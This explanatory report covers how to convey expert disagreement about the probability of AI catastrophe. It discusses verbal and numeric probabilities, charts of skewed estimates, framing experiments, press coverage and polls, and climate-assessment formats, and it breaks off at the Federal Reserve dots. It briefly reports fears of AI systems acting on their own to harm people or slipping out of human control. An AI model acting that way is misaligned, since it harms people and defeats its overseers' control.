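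Making an estimate more extreme than both forecasts can be sensible if the advisers have independent evidence, as in Lohn's example of two experts with separate reasons for doubt. But using words instead of numbers doesn't make evidence independent. Participants probably did not think that a second verbal forecast added more new information than a second number, according to Chicago Booth Review's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds*. None of the other explanations that Mislavsky and Gaertig tested had strong support. People can make the opposite mistake with numbers, since they often ignore whether advisers are independent, as Strueder and Windschitl note.

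Suppose three AI researchers each put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. A reader who sees the three numbers will probably estimate the risk at about 10%. If all three instead call a catastrophe "unlikely", she may conclude that it is very unlikely. Most researchers in the 2023 survey gave low probabilities, so an article that reported many of their estimates in words could make the risk seem smaller than any of them thought.

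Readers also disagree about what probability words mean. Budescu and colleagues (2009) asked people what numbers they thought the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, meant by terms such as "very unlikely" and "likely". Even readers who had the official definitions often interpreted the terms differently. Putting the numbers beside the words helps more. In an experiment with terms that American intelligence agencies use, average agreement with the official meanings was 66% when the numbers followed each term in brackets and 32% when readers had no definitions.

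Verbal scales are also too coarse for small probabilities. On a scale that NATO adopted in 2016, any probability below 10% is "highly unlikely". That label would cover six of the ten invented estimates in the earlier example, those from 0 to 5%, even though the safety tests in that example would be well worth their cost at 5% but not at 0.1%.

### Small probabilities with a few very high estimates

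The ten estimates were 0, 0.1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. The distribution is skewed, with mostly low values and a few very high ones. "Experts put the risk between 0 and 80%" is true, but a reader could reasonably take it to mean that nobody knows.

A reader who assumes a bell curve would place the typical expert at 40%, eight times the median. Similarly, Benjamin and Budescu's students guessed about 25 inches when they saw only forecasts of 10 and 40. Other readers may pick the part of the range that suits them. Van der Bles and colleagues cite research in which people's existing beliefs about climate change and gun laws affected how they thought values were distributed within a range.

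Giving the range of the middle six estimates, 1% to 20%, only partly solves the problem. The midpoint of that range is 10.5%, about twice the median, so readers also need the median.

People may also discount the high estimates when they see that a set of estimates is lopsided. In Benjamin and Budescu's second study, participants' best guesses fell further below the average of the forecasts when the two ranges were unbalanced. With p(doom), a similar shift would bring readers' guesses closer to the typical expert's estimate but further from the mean, and the mean matters more for some decisions. However, the sea-level forecasts differed by a factor of four at most, while p(doom) estimates can differ by a factor of hundreds.

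Differences that large are hard to show on a chart. On a chart 10 centimetres wide that runs from 0 to 100%, the estimates of 0.1% and 1% are less than a millimetre apart, while 40% and 80% are four centimetres apart. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the probability by the same amount, a chart of the same width running from 0.01% to 100% puts the first pair 2.5 centimetres apart and the second pair about 0.75. But a logarithmic scale cannot show zero, and 1% falls exactly in the middle of this one, where a hurried reader could mistake it for an even chance.

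A histogram, which shows how many estimates fall in each band, doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to choose the bands:

| Equal bands | Experts | Unequal bands | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to under 20% | 7 | Under 1% | 2 |
| 20 to under 40% | 1 | 1 to under 5% | 2 |
| 40 to under 60% | 1 | 5 to under 10% | 2 |
| 60 to under 80% | 0 | 10 to under 25% | 2 |
| 80 to 100% | 1 | 25% or more | 2 |

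Most of the ten experts seem to agree that the risk is small when the bands are equal, but the same ten seem to be spread evenly across every possible view when the bands are unequal.

Bands could instead begin and end at the action thresholds. In the earlier example, three bands divided at 0.5% and 15% would contain two, five and three experts' estimates, so readers could see how many estimates justify the safety tests and how many justify the pause. But the thresholds depend on disputed guesses about costs and benefits, which the chart would have to explain.

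## Experiments with messages about AI

No published or registered trial appears to have randomly assigned people to see the same AI risk estimates presented as a median, a range or a full distribution. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with other messages about AI and from surveys on how the public sees AI researchers.

### Early and late forecasts of job losses

Forecasts of when AI will transform the economy differ by decades. *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), an article in *The Journal of Politics* by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, tests whether the date matters to the public. Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three forecasts, which placed job losses from "transformative AI" in 2026, 2030 or 2060.

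People who read an earlier date were generally no more concerned about job losses than people who read a later one, and they were no more likely to support a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three forecast groups and compared them with the control group, the forecasts increased concern about unemployment but made no difference to policy preferences. Reading about AI and job losses seems to have mattered more than how soon the losses were expected.

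UC Merced's press release *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that forecasts with shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, though the article's abstract is the better guide on that point. The release also reports that the forecasts didn't meaningfully change people's estimates of when job losses would occur. This matters for reporting on p(doom) because it suggests that readers don't simply adopt the forecasts they are given.

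The experiment detected no effect on policy views, but it could easily have missed one as small as the 97% message's effect on support for climate action. With about 610 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting a difference between two forecasts only if the difference was at least 0.16 standard deviations. People may also have believed the forecast without changing their minds about policy. For example, someone who thinks retraining is worth paying for whether the jobs disappear in 2030 or 2060 has no reason to change her answer.

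Zhang had found much the same in three earlier experiments, which the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) summarises. Making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

Researchers have also measured policy preferences after showing people other messages about AI. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested how presenting AI's environmental impact as either positive or negative affected the beliefs, policy preferences and intended behaviour of 2,142 Americans. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) recorded whether 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy signed online petitions. According to its subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential".

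### Headlines about extinction

Critics of p(doom) often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential threats, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

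The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| What people rated | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
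| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the drop of 0.42 supports the critics, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. Its result implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so a drop that large is unlikely, but a slight one is possible.

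People considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they read. Yet they rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. This is odd if they took extinction literally, although a ten-point scale leaves little room to rate anything above harms that people already consider serious. The result also complicates the argument that a 5% risk deserves attention because the loss would be so large, since it depends on readers seeing extinction as far worse than other harms.

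According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, Hoes and Gilardi's findings count against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A reader can worry about extinction and biased hiring software at the same time, but staff whom a regulator assigns full-time to one issue can't work on the other.

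### Concrete messages against catastrophic ones

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns trying to move people to act should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, but their data support a narrower conclusion.

A survey in October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. On average, messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

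This method ranks the messages against each other, so some would come last even if all 18 made people keener to act. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and did not record whether anyone signed a petition or contacted a representative, so they can't show that existential messages "fail to mobilize" people. Hoes and Gilardi found that such messages can at least change beliefs.

Each theme had three messages, so a single wording can also change the average a great deal. The average for mental health would have been neutral without one message about an AI therapist, which pulled it down.

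Trippenbach and colleagues draw on other research to suggest that messages about extinction do badly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They didn't test any of these explanations. The first fits their results badly, because weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, and so do the teenage suicides that focus groups kept mentioning when they discussed children. A simpler possible explanation is that many people find extinction by AI unlikely, which Trippenbach and colleagues report from opinion polls.

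Their recommendation also has a difficulty, because people in the focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to them as a political issue, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

The recommendation is about how to build demand for regulation. Even if it is right, a message about jobs could be the best way to get people to sign a petition, and readers could still learn nothing from it about what experts think of catastrophic risk.

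### A public event at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. After Soares's 13-minute talk, the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event.

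The mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change. People chose from seven bands, and Kestin and Soares counted each band as its midpoint, so the median could only move in large jumps. Of the 89 people whose answers they could match, 29 moved to a higher band, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same band.

Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the rise the event caused. People sometimes raise their answers just because they are asked the same question twice, as the control group did in the American replication of the 97% experiment. The Harvard audience may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the poll was anonymous.

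The sample was also self-selected, since participants had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their estimates were already ten times the researchers' median of 5%, though the Harvard question included the assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their answers. About 180 people attended and 129 answered the first survey, but 40 of those could not be matched to a second. If people who found the talk unconvincing were less likely to answer again, the matched sample exaggerates the shift.

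The talk's effect seemed to depend on what people already knew. Of the 15 who said they had heard a little about the arguments before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Similarly, informed people in the adversarial collaboration barely changed their estimates. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and people impressed by the talk might have remembered knowing less beforehand than they actually did.

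The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimates also rose, from 17% to 28%, so hearing objections alongside the main argument did not leave this audience unable to judge. But they heard one committed advocate and a moderator, which is different from hearing that hundreds of researchers disagree. The survey didn't measure what they thought other experts believed, so it is unclear whether they left with a more accurate picture of the field.

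### Messages that scientists agree about AI's benefits

Researchers have also tested messages in AI's favour. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments based on the gateway belief model. The consensus messages made people think that more scientists agreed. People who perceived more agreement tended to have more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. These beliefs and hope were associated with more support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness of it.

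The two routes are easy to confuse. Suppose someone reads that most scientists expect AI to help doctors detect cancer earlier. On the belief route, she concludes that the technology probably works, so she supports the research. On the hope route, she supports the research because the message makes her feel that a better future is possible.

The relative strength of the two routes depended on "collective scientific efficacy", people's confidence that scientists can work together effectively. The belief route was stronger when this confidence was low, and the hope route was stronger when it was higher.

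These were indirect effects, so Kahan's objection to the original gateway studies applies here too.

The experiments are still a reminder that consensus messages don't inherently favor one political direction. A message about the dangers of climate change may increase support for restrictions, while one about the benefits of AI may increase support for developing it. Nobody has tested how the efficacy result applies to p(doom). Readers who learn that researchers' estimates range from near zero to near certainty may doubt that those researchers can work together, which might weaken a message that relies on hope.

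### What people think AI researchers believe

A message about expert opinion can correct people only if they are wrong about what experts think. Many people underestimate the scientific consensus on climate change. For AI, the best evidence on whether people misjudge expert opinion concerns a different contested question, whether AI could have experiences such as seeing or feeling pain.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. About half of each group estimated the probability that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034, then guessed each group's median answer.

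| Who guessed | Whose median they guessed | Actual median | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | AI researchers | 25% | 48% |
| AI researchers | AI researchers | 25% | 44% |
| Public | Public | 30% | 44% |
| AI researchers | Public | 30% | 53% |

The public's median was only five points above the researchers', so the two groups agreed far more than either realised. Researchers also overestimated their colleagues' answers by 19 points, so a journalist who asks one AI researcher what "most people in the field" believe should treat the answer with caution.

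Some of this error may arise because people sometimes answer 50% when they have no idea, and the public's median guess about researchers was exactly 50%. The other half of the participants answered a version that avoids this problem, naming the year by which such AI would have a 50% chance of existing. Both groups' actual median was 2050, and most people's guesses about their own group were close to this, with the same median. But the public's median guess for researchers was 2035, and the researchers' median guess for the public was 2040, so each group still thought the other expected conscious machines sooner than it actually did. The average guesses were later than 2050 because some people named very distant years.

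Dreksler and colleagues say it is unclear whether the errors come from the question format or from something specific to this subject, so the public might not make the same mistake about catastrophe. If it does, learning the researchers' actual median would give people a more accurate view of what experts believe but could also make people less worried.

### Trust in AI scientists

How readers respond to experts' estimates also depends on what they think of the experts. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared Americans' views of different scientists, using samples of about 1,500 to 1,700 adults. The scores below run from 1 to 5, and higher is always more favourable.

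| | Climate scientists, 2023 | Scientists in general, 2025 | AI scientists, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.83 | 3.91 | 3.65 |
| Trustworthy | 3.62 | 3.56 | 2.97 |
| Share my values | 3.31 | 3.19 | 2.67 |
| Free of bias in their area | 3.31 | 3.24 | 2.79 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.99 | 2.85 | 2.33 |

People rated AI scientists as nearly as competent as climate scientists but much less trustworthy. Stressing a researcher's prizes or publications therefore addresses competence, which people doubt less. Stating who employs the researcher, and whether that employer gains from the warning, would do more to help readers decide whether to trust the researcher.

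Public opinion of AI scientists did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, even as more Americans used AI, so unfamiliarity with AI is probably not the whole explanation. Respondents may also have pictured technology executives when they read "AI scientists", which would make the scores a weaker measure of how the public sees the academics who answer expert surveys.

The gap between liberals' and conservatives' overall scores was 1.32 points for climate scientists but only 0.28 for AI scientists in 2025. Readers are therefore less likely to reject what an AI researcher says out of political loyalty than what a climate scientist says. Kahan feared that this reaction would undermine climate messages. This could change if the parties take opposite positions on AI.

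Distrust might make an honest report of disagreement more believable. In the earlier example based on Orchinik and colleagues' experiment, a reader thought there was a 50% chance that a field was biased, and news that its experts were nearly unanimous raised that to 65%. By the same arithmetic, news that they were not nearly unanimous should lower it from 50% to 26%, because a biased field would probably have agreed. Her confidence in the claim would also fall from 50% to 26%. No experiment has tested whether people reason this way about AI researchers.

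### What a direct test would require

None of these studies tested how people respond to reported expert disagreement about AI catastrophe, though each contains part of such a test:

| Study | What people read or heard | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang | One of three conflicting forecasts | Catastrophe, and a chance to see the forecasts together |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines about one kind of risk or benefit | Opposing expert views of the same risk |
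| Trippenbach and colleagues | Short campaign messages | Expert estimates, and a control group |
| Kestin and Soares | An advocate answering counterarguments | The spread of expert opinion, and a control group |
| *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* | Scientists agreeing about AI | Catastrophe and disagreement |

In June 2026, Bottan and Preuss registered *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment with a planned 1,500 participants. Participants watch videos about whether technology replaces workers or makes them more productive, then answer questions about AI regulation and other policies. Some later read that "economists believe" AI may increase the returns to owning assets, but they aren't told how many economists believe this. The experiment therefore doesn't test how people respond to reports of expert disagreement about AI catastrophe.

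The missing trial would be practical, though its size depends on what it needs to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about this many people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

In earlier experiments, the 97% message changed perceived consensus by d = 0.47 in the 27-country study, reports of disagreement changed attitudes and beliefs by about 0.12, and the 97% message changed support for climate action by at most 0.05. If the effects were this large, comparing a median, a range, a dot display and a disagreement map would take about 300 people in total to detect a change in what readers think experts believe, 4,400 to detect a change in attitudes, and 25,000 to detect a change in policy support. These are minimums, because two formats that present the same estimates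 will probably differ less than a message and no message. A trial with as many participants as Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments combined could show which format best conveys what experts think, but it would probably miss a small difference in support for a policy.

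## How news reports and official assessments have presented divided experts

Journalists and official bodies have had to summarise disagreements among experts without waiting for such a trial. They have made mistakes that the experiments did not cover, both on AI and on older subjects such as the climate.

### Press accounts of the 2023 survey

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines about the survey by Grace and colleagues were variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. A press release about the survey also led with the 5% median, then compared the mean to Russian roulette.

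Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers carries a 16.7% chance of death, close to the 16.2% mean answer to the question about future AI advances. But that mean is an average of very different answers, unlike the odds for a revolver, which everyone can agree on by counting the chambers. More than half of respondents (53%) gave less than 10%.

One news report mistook the 5% probability for 5% of the respondents. Its readers would think that about 139 of the 2,778 researchers were pessimistic and the rest were unconcerned, when about half of those who answered gave a probability of 5% or more. The mistake is easy to make because an accurate sentence has two proportions, the share of researchers and the probability they gave. Writing "half of the researchers put the chance at one in twenty or higher" makes them harder to confuse.

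Scientific American reported the result correctly and focused on researchers who objected to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had declined to take part. He complained that many questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that for some of them respondents had to assume machines would eventually outperform humans at every task. But the direct questions about extinction or disempowerment did not include that assumption, so the assumption can't explain the headline figure.

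Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He said it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Yet respondents gave higher estimates when the question named a broad mechanism, loss of control. A much more detailed scenario might have lowered the estimates, but the survey contains no evidence that vagueness inflated them.

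Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to take the survey because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers. She suspected that busy senior researchers were less likely to respond, and pointed out that the survey left out the leading AI ethics conferences. Including them might well have lowered the estimates, though nobody has measured by how much.

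Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good and has increasingly focused on AI risk. Katja Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI-caused extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think. The funding is a reason to check the questions and the sample carefully, which readers can do because the team published both.

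The objections justify the article's subheading, which says the survey "may have been biased", but not its headline, which says the survey exaggerates the risk. None of the critics offered a better estimate, and Dietterich concluded that careful research on each risk would be more useful than another poll. The article also shows how hard it is to report a dispute about expert disagreement. It quotes several critics and one defender, but gives readers no way to tell how many AI researchers share the critics' view.

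### The dispute over a 23% forecast

Forecasting experts can misreport a percentage too. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. When it announced the first results, the Institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In this scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer.

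The Institute had instead asked panellists to imagine a vote in December 2030, in which the panel would choose whether the slow, moderate or rapid scenario best matched reality. Each panellist then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one. This method lets the Institute score the forecasts, because a vote has a definite result, while nobody can say objectively whether a scenario with so many parts has come true.

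A predicted share of the vote is not a probability, however. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win the election. Three invented panellists show how little the 23% reveals about the chance that the rapid scenario will win:

| What the panellist expects | Average predicted vote for "rapid" | Chance that "rapid" gets the most votes |
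|---|---|---|
| It will certainly get 23% | 23% | 0% |
| A 20% chance that it gets 75%, and an 80% chance that it gets 10% | 23% | 20% |
| A 50% chance that it gets 46%, with the rest split evenly, and a 50% chance that it gets nothing | 23% | 50% |

The original wording was also faulty because a scenario can be the best match of the three without being a good one. Panellists might choose "rapid" in 2030 because AI had transformed software and science, even if it had cured no cancers.

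A critic raised both problems online in November 2025. The Institute first agreed to say that the figure referred to the best-matching scenario. After further criticism, it changed the report and the announcement to the clumsier but accurate statement that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

An automated summary under the corrected announcement still said that experts gave "only a 23% chance" to very rapid progress. The announcement also contained an unrelated 23%, the share of experts who predicted that AI would master a difficult mathematics benchmark by the end of 2030. A hurried reader could therefore confuse three different meanings of the same figure.

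The Institute was more successful at conveying disagreement. Besides medians, it reported what the quarters of experts with the highest and lowest forecasts expected. For example, the highest quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least half of sales of newly approved drugs in the US in 2040, while the lowest quarter expected 10% or less.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

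Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, took care to describe Coxon's argument accurately. Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate, not that it was fake. He thought researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

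The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

Hubinger uses "we" only for the belief that extinction is possible. The estimate is his own, as Stanciuc pointed out. The same article says that "everyone involved" seems to believe the risk is real and that nobody thinks they can stop alone. This may accurately describe Coxon, Hubinger and their closest colleagues, but a reader could easily think it refers to AI researchers in general.

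The 2023 survey could have put Hubinger's estimate in context. Of the respondents who considered extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, 41% gave a probability of 10% or more. Hubinger's estimate stood out for its deadline, because he gave extinction alone a higher probability within ten years than most of those respondents gave to either outcome within a century.

On 10 September, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, an influential AI safety researcher, now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His statement supports Hubinger's general concern, but it gives no percentage and does not mention extinction. People could survive a permanent loss of control. The word "reaffirm" in the headline makes the researchers' positions sound closer than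 the quoted words do.

Critics responded within days. On 16 September, Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argued that talk of extinction benefits people in the industry by drawing attention away from present harms. She pointed to a public database of more than 1,600 incidents involving AI, including a self-driving car that struck a child and a deepfake scam that cheated an 86-year-old woman out of nearly $1 million.

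She is right that a famous expert's p(doom) rests on the expert's reputation, since there is no agreed method for calculating it. But she also says that studies show experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's, citing a passage where Grace and colleagues admit that experts often forecast poorly. That passage doesn't show that the public would do as well. She adds that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. That record is a good reason to distrust prophets, but it couldn't include a correct prediction, because nobody would have survived to record one.

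The order of events matters when summarising the dispute. A resignation statement that gave no probability prompted one man to offer an estimate. A researcher who was describing a different outcome then supported that estimate, and a writer who rejects such estimates altogether criticised it. Nobody in this exchange had new survey data, so it showed very little about whether AI researchers as a group had become more worried.

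### What the polls can show

Two large American polls followed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that the public wanted AI development slowed but not stopped. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% of them thought AI was developing too fast, and that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

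Earlier polls had produced similar results, so these are not clearly the public's response to the warnings. In 2025, Axios' *Americans to business* reported that 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. In a March 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), more people wanted government policy to restrict AI use than to promote it.

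Answers to the question about speed can be compared more closely. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives results from 2023. Figures for 2026 come from a Fox News poll reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, and a May poll by YouGov (2026).

| Poll | Date | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
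|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS | 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Fox News | January 2026 | 59% | 33% | 6% | – |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov | May 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | – |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

A writer could say that concern in September had risen by five points compared with January, or fallen by seven compared with May. The comparison with February suggests no change, but this is uncertain because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% said "too quickly", 11 points more than in September. However, we can't assume that the unsure respondents would have divided the same way if pushed to choose.

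Chance alone can also produce small differences between polls. The AP-NORC poll has a margin of error of 2.9 points, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of about four. Changes in wording can widen the differences. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question about three weeks after its early May poll, the share answering "too quickly" was lower by six points among Democrats, ten among Independents and two among Republicans. Poll results can therefore shift by as much as the September warnings could plausibly have moved them, even with no comparable event between polls.

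Concern was also growing before Coxon resigned. In July, Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported that nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. In August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) described rising concern among young people, especially about jobs. If opinion was already moving this way, a September poll would probably have found more concern than one from early in the year even if Coxon and Hubinger had said nothing.

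Other events in September could also have pushed opinion in different directions. Ortutay and Sanders mention AI company leaders calling for a slowdown, President Trump's opposition to one, and campaign disputes over data centres before the midterm elections. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of Republicans said that AI was developing too fast, compared with about two-thirds in both YouGov polls in the spring. Some Republicans may have adopted the president's position, or the difference may come from the two pollsters' questions and panels.

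A poll from 18 to 21 September, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found another party gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considering the risks of AI very serious. The earlier finding that Americans' trust in AI scientists depended little on politics may not apply to their views of the risk.

Only a randomised experiment could isolate the effect of the warnings. A weaker alternative would be to compare people interviewed just before 8 September with similar people asked the same questions just after. Interviews held more than two weeks later can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effects of later events.

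The published AP-NORC results also cover what people want but not what they think experts believe, so they can't show whether anyone came away from the coverage with an accurate picture of expert opinion. The AP story comes closest to describing paralysis when it quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, who said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He had been talking about *The Terminator*, and his main concern was losing his job, so there is no reason to think that disagreement among experts made him feel powerless.

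### Two scales for climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has spent decades on the same problem as the AI surveys, and uses two scales to deal with it. Its confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and describes how well founded a statement is. Authors assign a level by considering how much good evidence there is and how far it agrees. The likelihood scale gives the probability of an outcome, when the authors think they know enough to estimate one:

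| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Rating confidence separately from probability keeps readers from confusing the two. "Low confidence that sea level will rise by two metres" means that the evidence is thin or conflicting, not that such a rise is improbable. By the same standard, any statement about the probability of AI catastrophe would probably get low confidence, since the evidence is limited and experts disagree. An assessment that reported only that rating would accurately describe the state of knowledge, but readers couldn't tell whether all experts say 1% or half say 1% and half say 50%.

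The scales can also hide what matters most to a decision. Experts often disagree about rare disasters, so a panel that reports only what its authors agree on may leave those disasters out. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) criticized the IPCC for this in *The Limits of Consensus*, using ice sheets as their main example.

In 2001, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by between 9 and 88 centimetres by 2100. Its 2007 report gave a range of 18 to 59 centimetres by the last decade of the century. The new range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the authors thought the published research was too weak to support an estimate. The lower maximum was therefore less reassuring than it looked. The published range had narrowed even though scientists had recently seen some glaciers speed up and were becoming less sure how the ice sheets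 would behave.

The IPCC's summary stated the exclusion and warned that larger rises were possible. Oppenheimer and colleagues worried about emphasis, because policymakers tend to remember the numbers and forget the caveat. They accepted that consensus had been valuable in establishing that climate change was real, but argued that governments now also needed to hear about the extreme possibilities on which scientists had not agreed.

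A later IPCC report shows one way to present both the range that most of the evidence supports and the danger outside it. In 2021, the panel gave a likely range for sea level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 if emissions were very high. It separately said, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres, because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. A report on AI could similarly give the middle half of experts' estimates, then explain what the most worried experts fear and why others disagree.

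### One row for each expert

Morgan and Keith (1995) interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists for *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts*. They asked each scientist for a full probability distribution for each of several quantities, including climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. They charted the answers side by side, with a separate box and line for each scientist, so the scientists did not need to agree.

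In this format, the length of each scientist's line shows how unsure that person was, and the distance between the lines shows how far the scientists disagreed. Most gave broad, overlapping distributions centred on a few degrees of warming, but one gave a narrow distribution near zero. His answer would have shifted an average only slightly, and readers would not have learned that anyone held his view or that he was among the most certain.

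Morgan and Keith did not combine the experts' distributions, and Keith later warned against averaging the judgments of experts who hold different models. They also asked the scientists what a large research programme would achieve in 15 years. Many saw a real chance that it would leave them more uncertain about climate sensitivity, because research can uncover new complications. That possibility weakens the argument for postponing a decision until the experts agree.

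The chart covers sixteen scientists chosen for their expertise, so it can show which views exist but not how common they are. A reader who counts the rows might misjudge support for the outlier. The format is also hard to apply directly to p(doom). An expert can give a range of values for climate sensitivity because it is a quantity, but a catastrophe either happens or does not, and her uncertainty about that is already part of her probability. A chart for AI could instead show each expert's probability distribution for the date of some capability, or how far she thinks her estimate might move after a year of study.

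### The Federal Reserve's dots

The US Federal Reserve publishes a simpler chart every three months. Up to 19 policymakers each contribute one anonymous dot per forecast year, marking the interest rate they consider appropriate at the end of that year.

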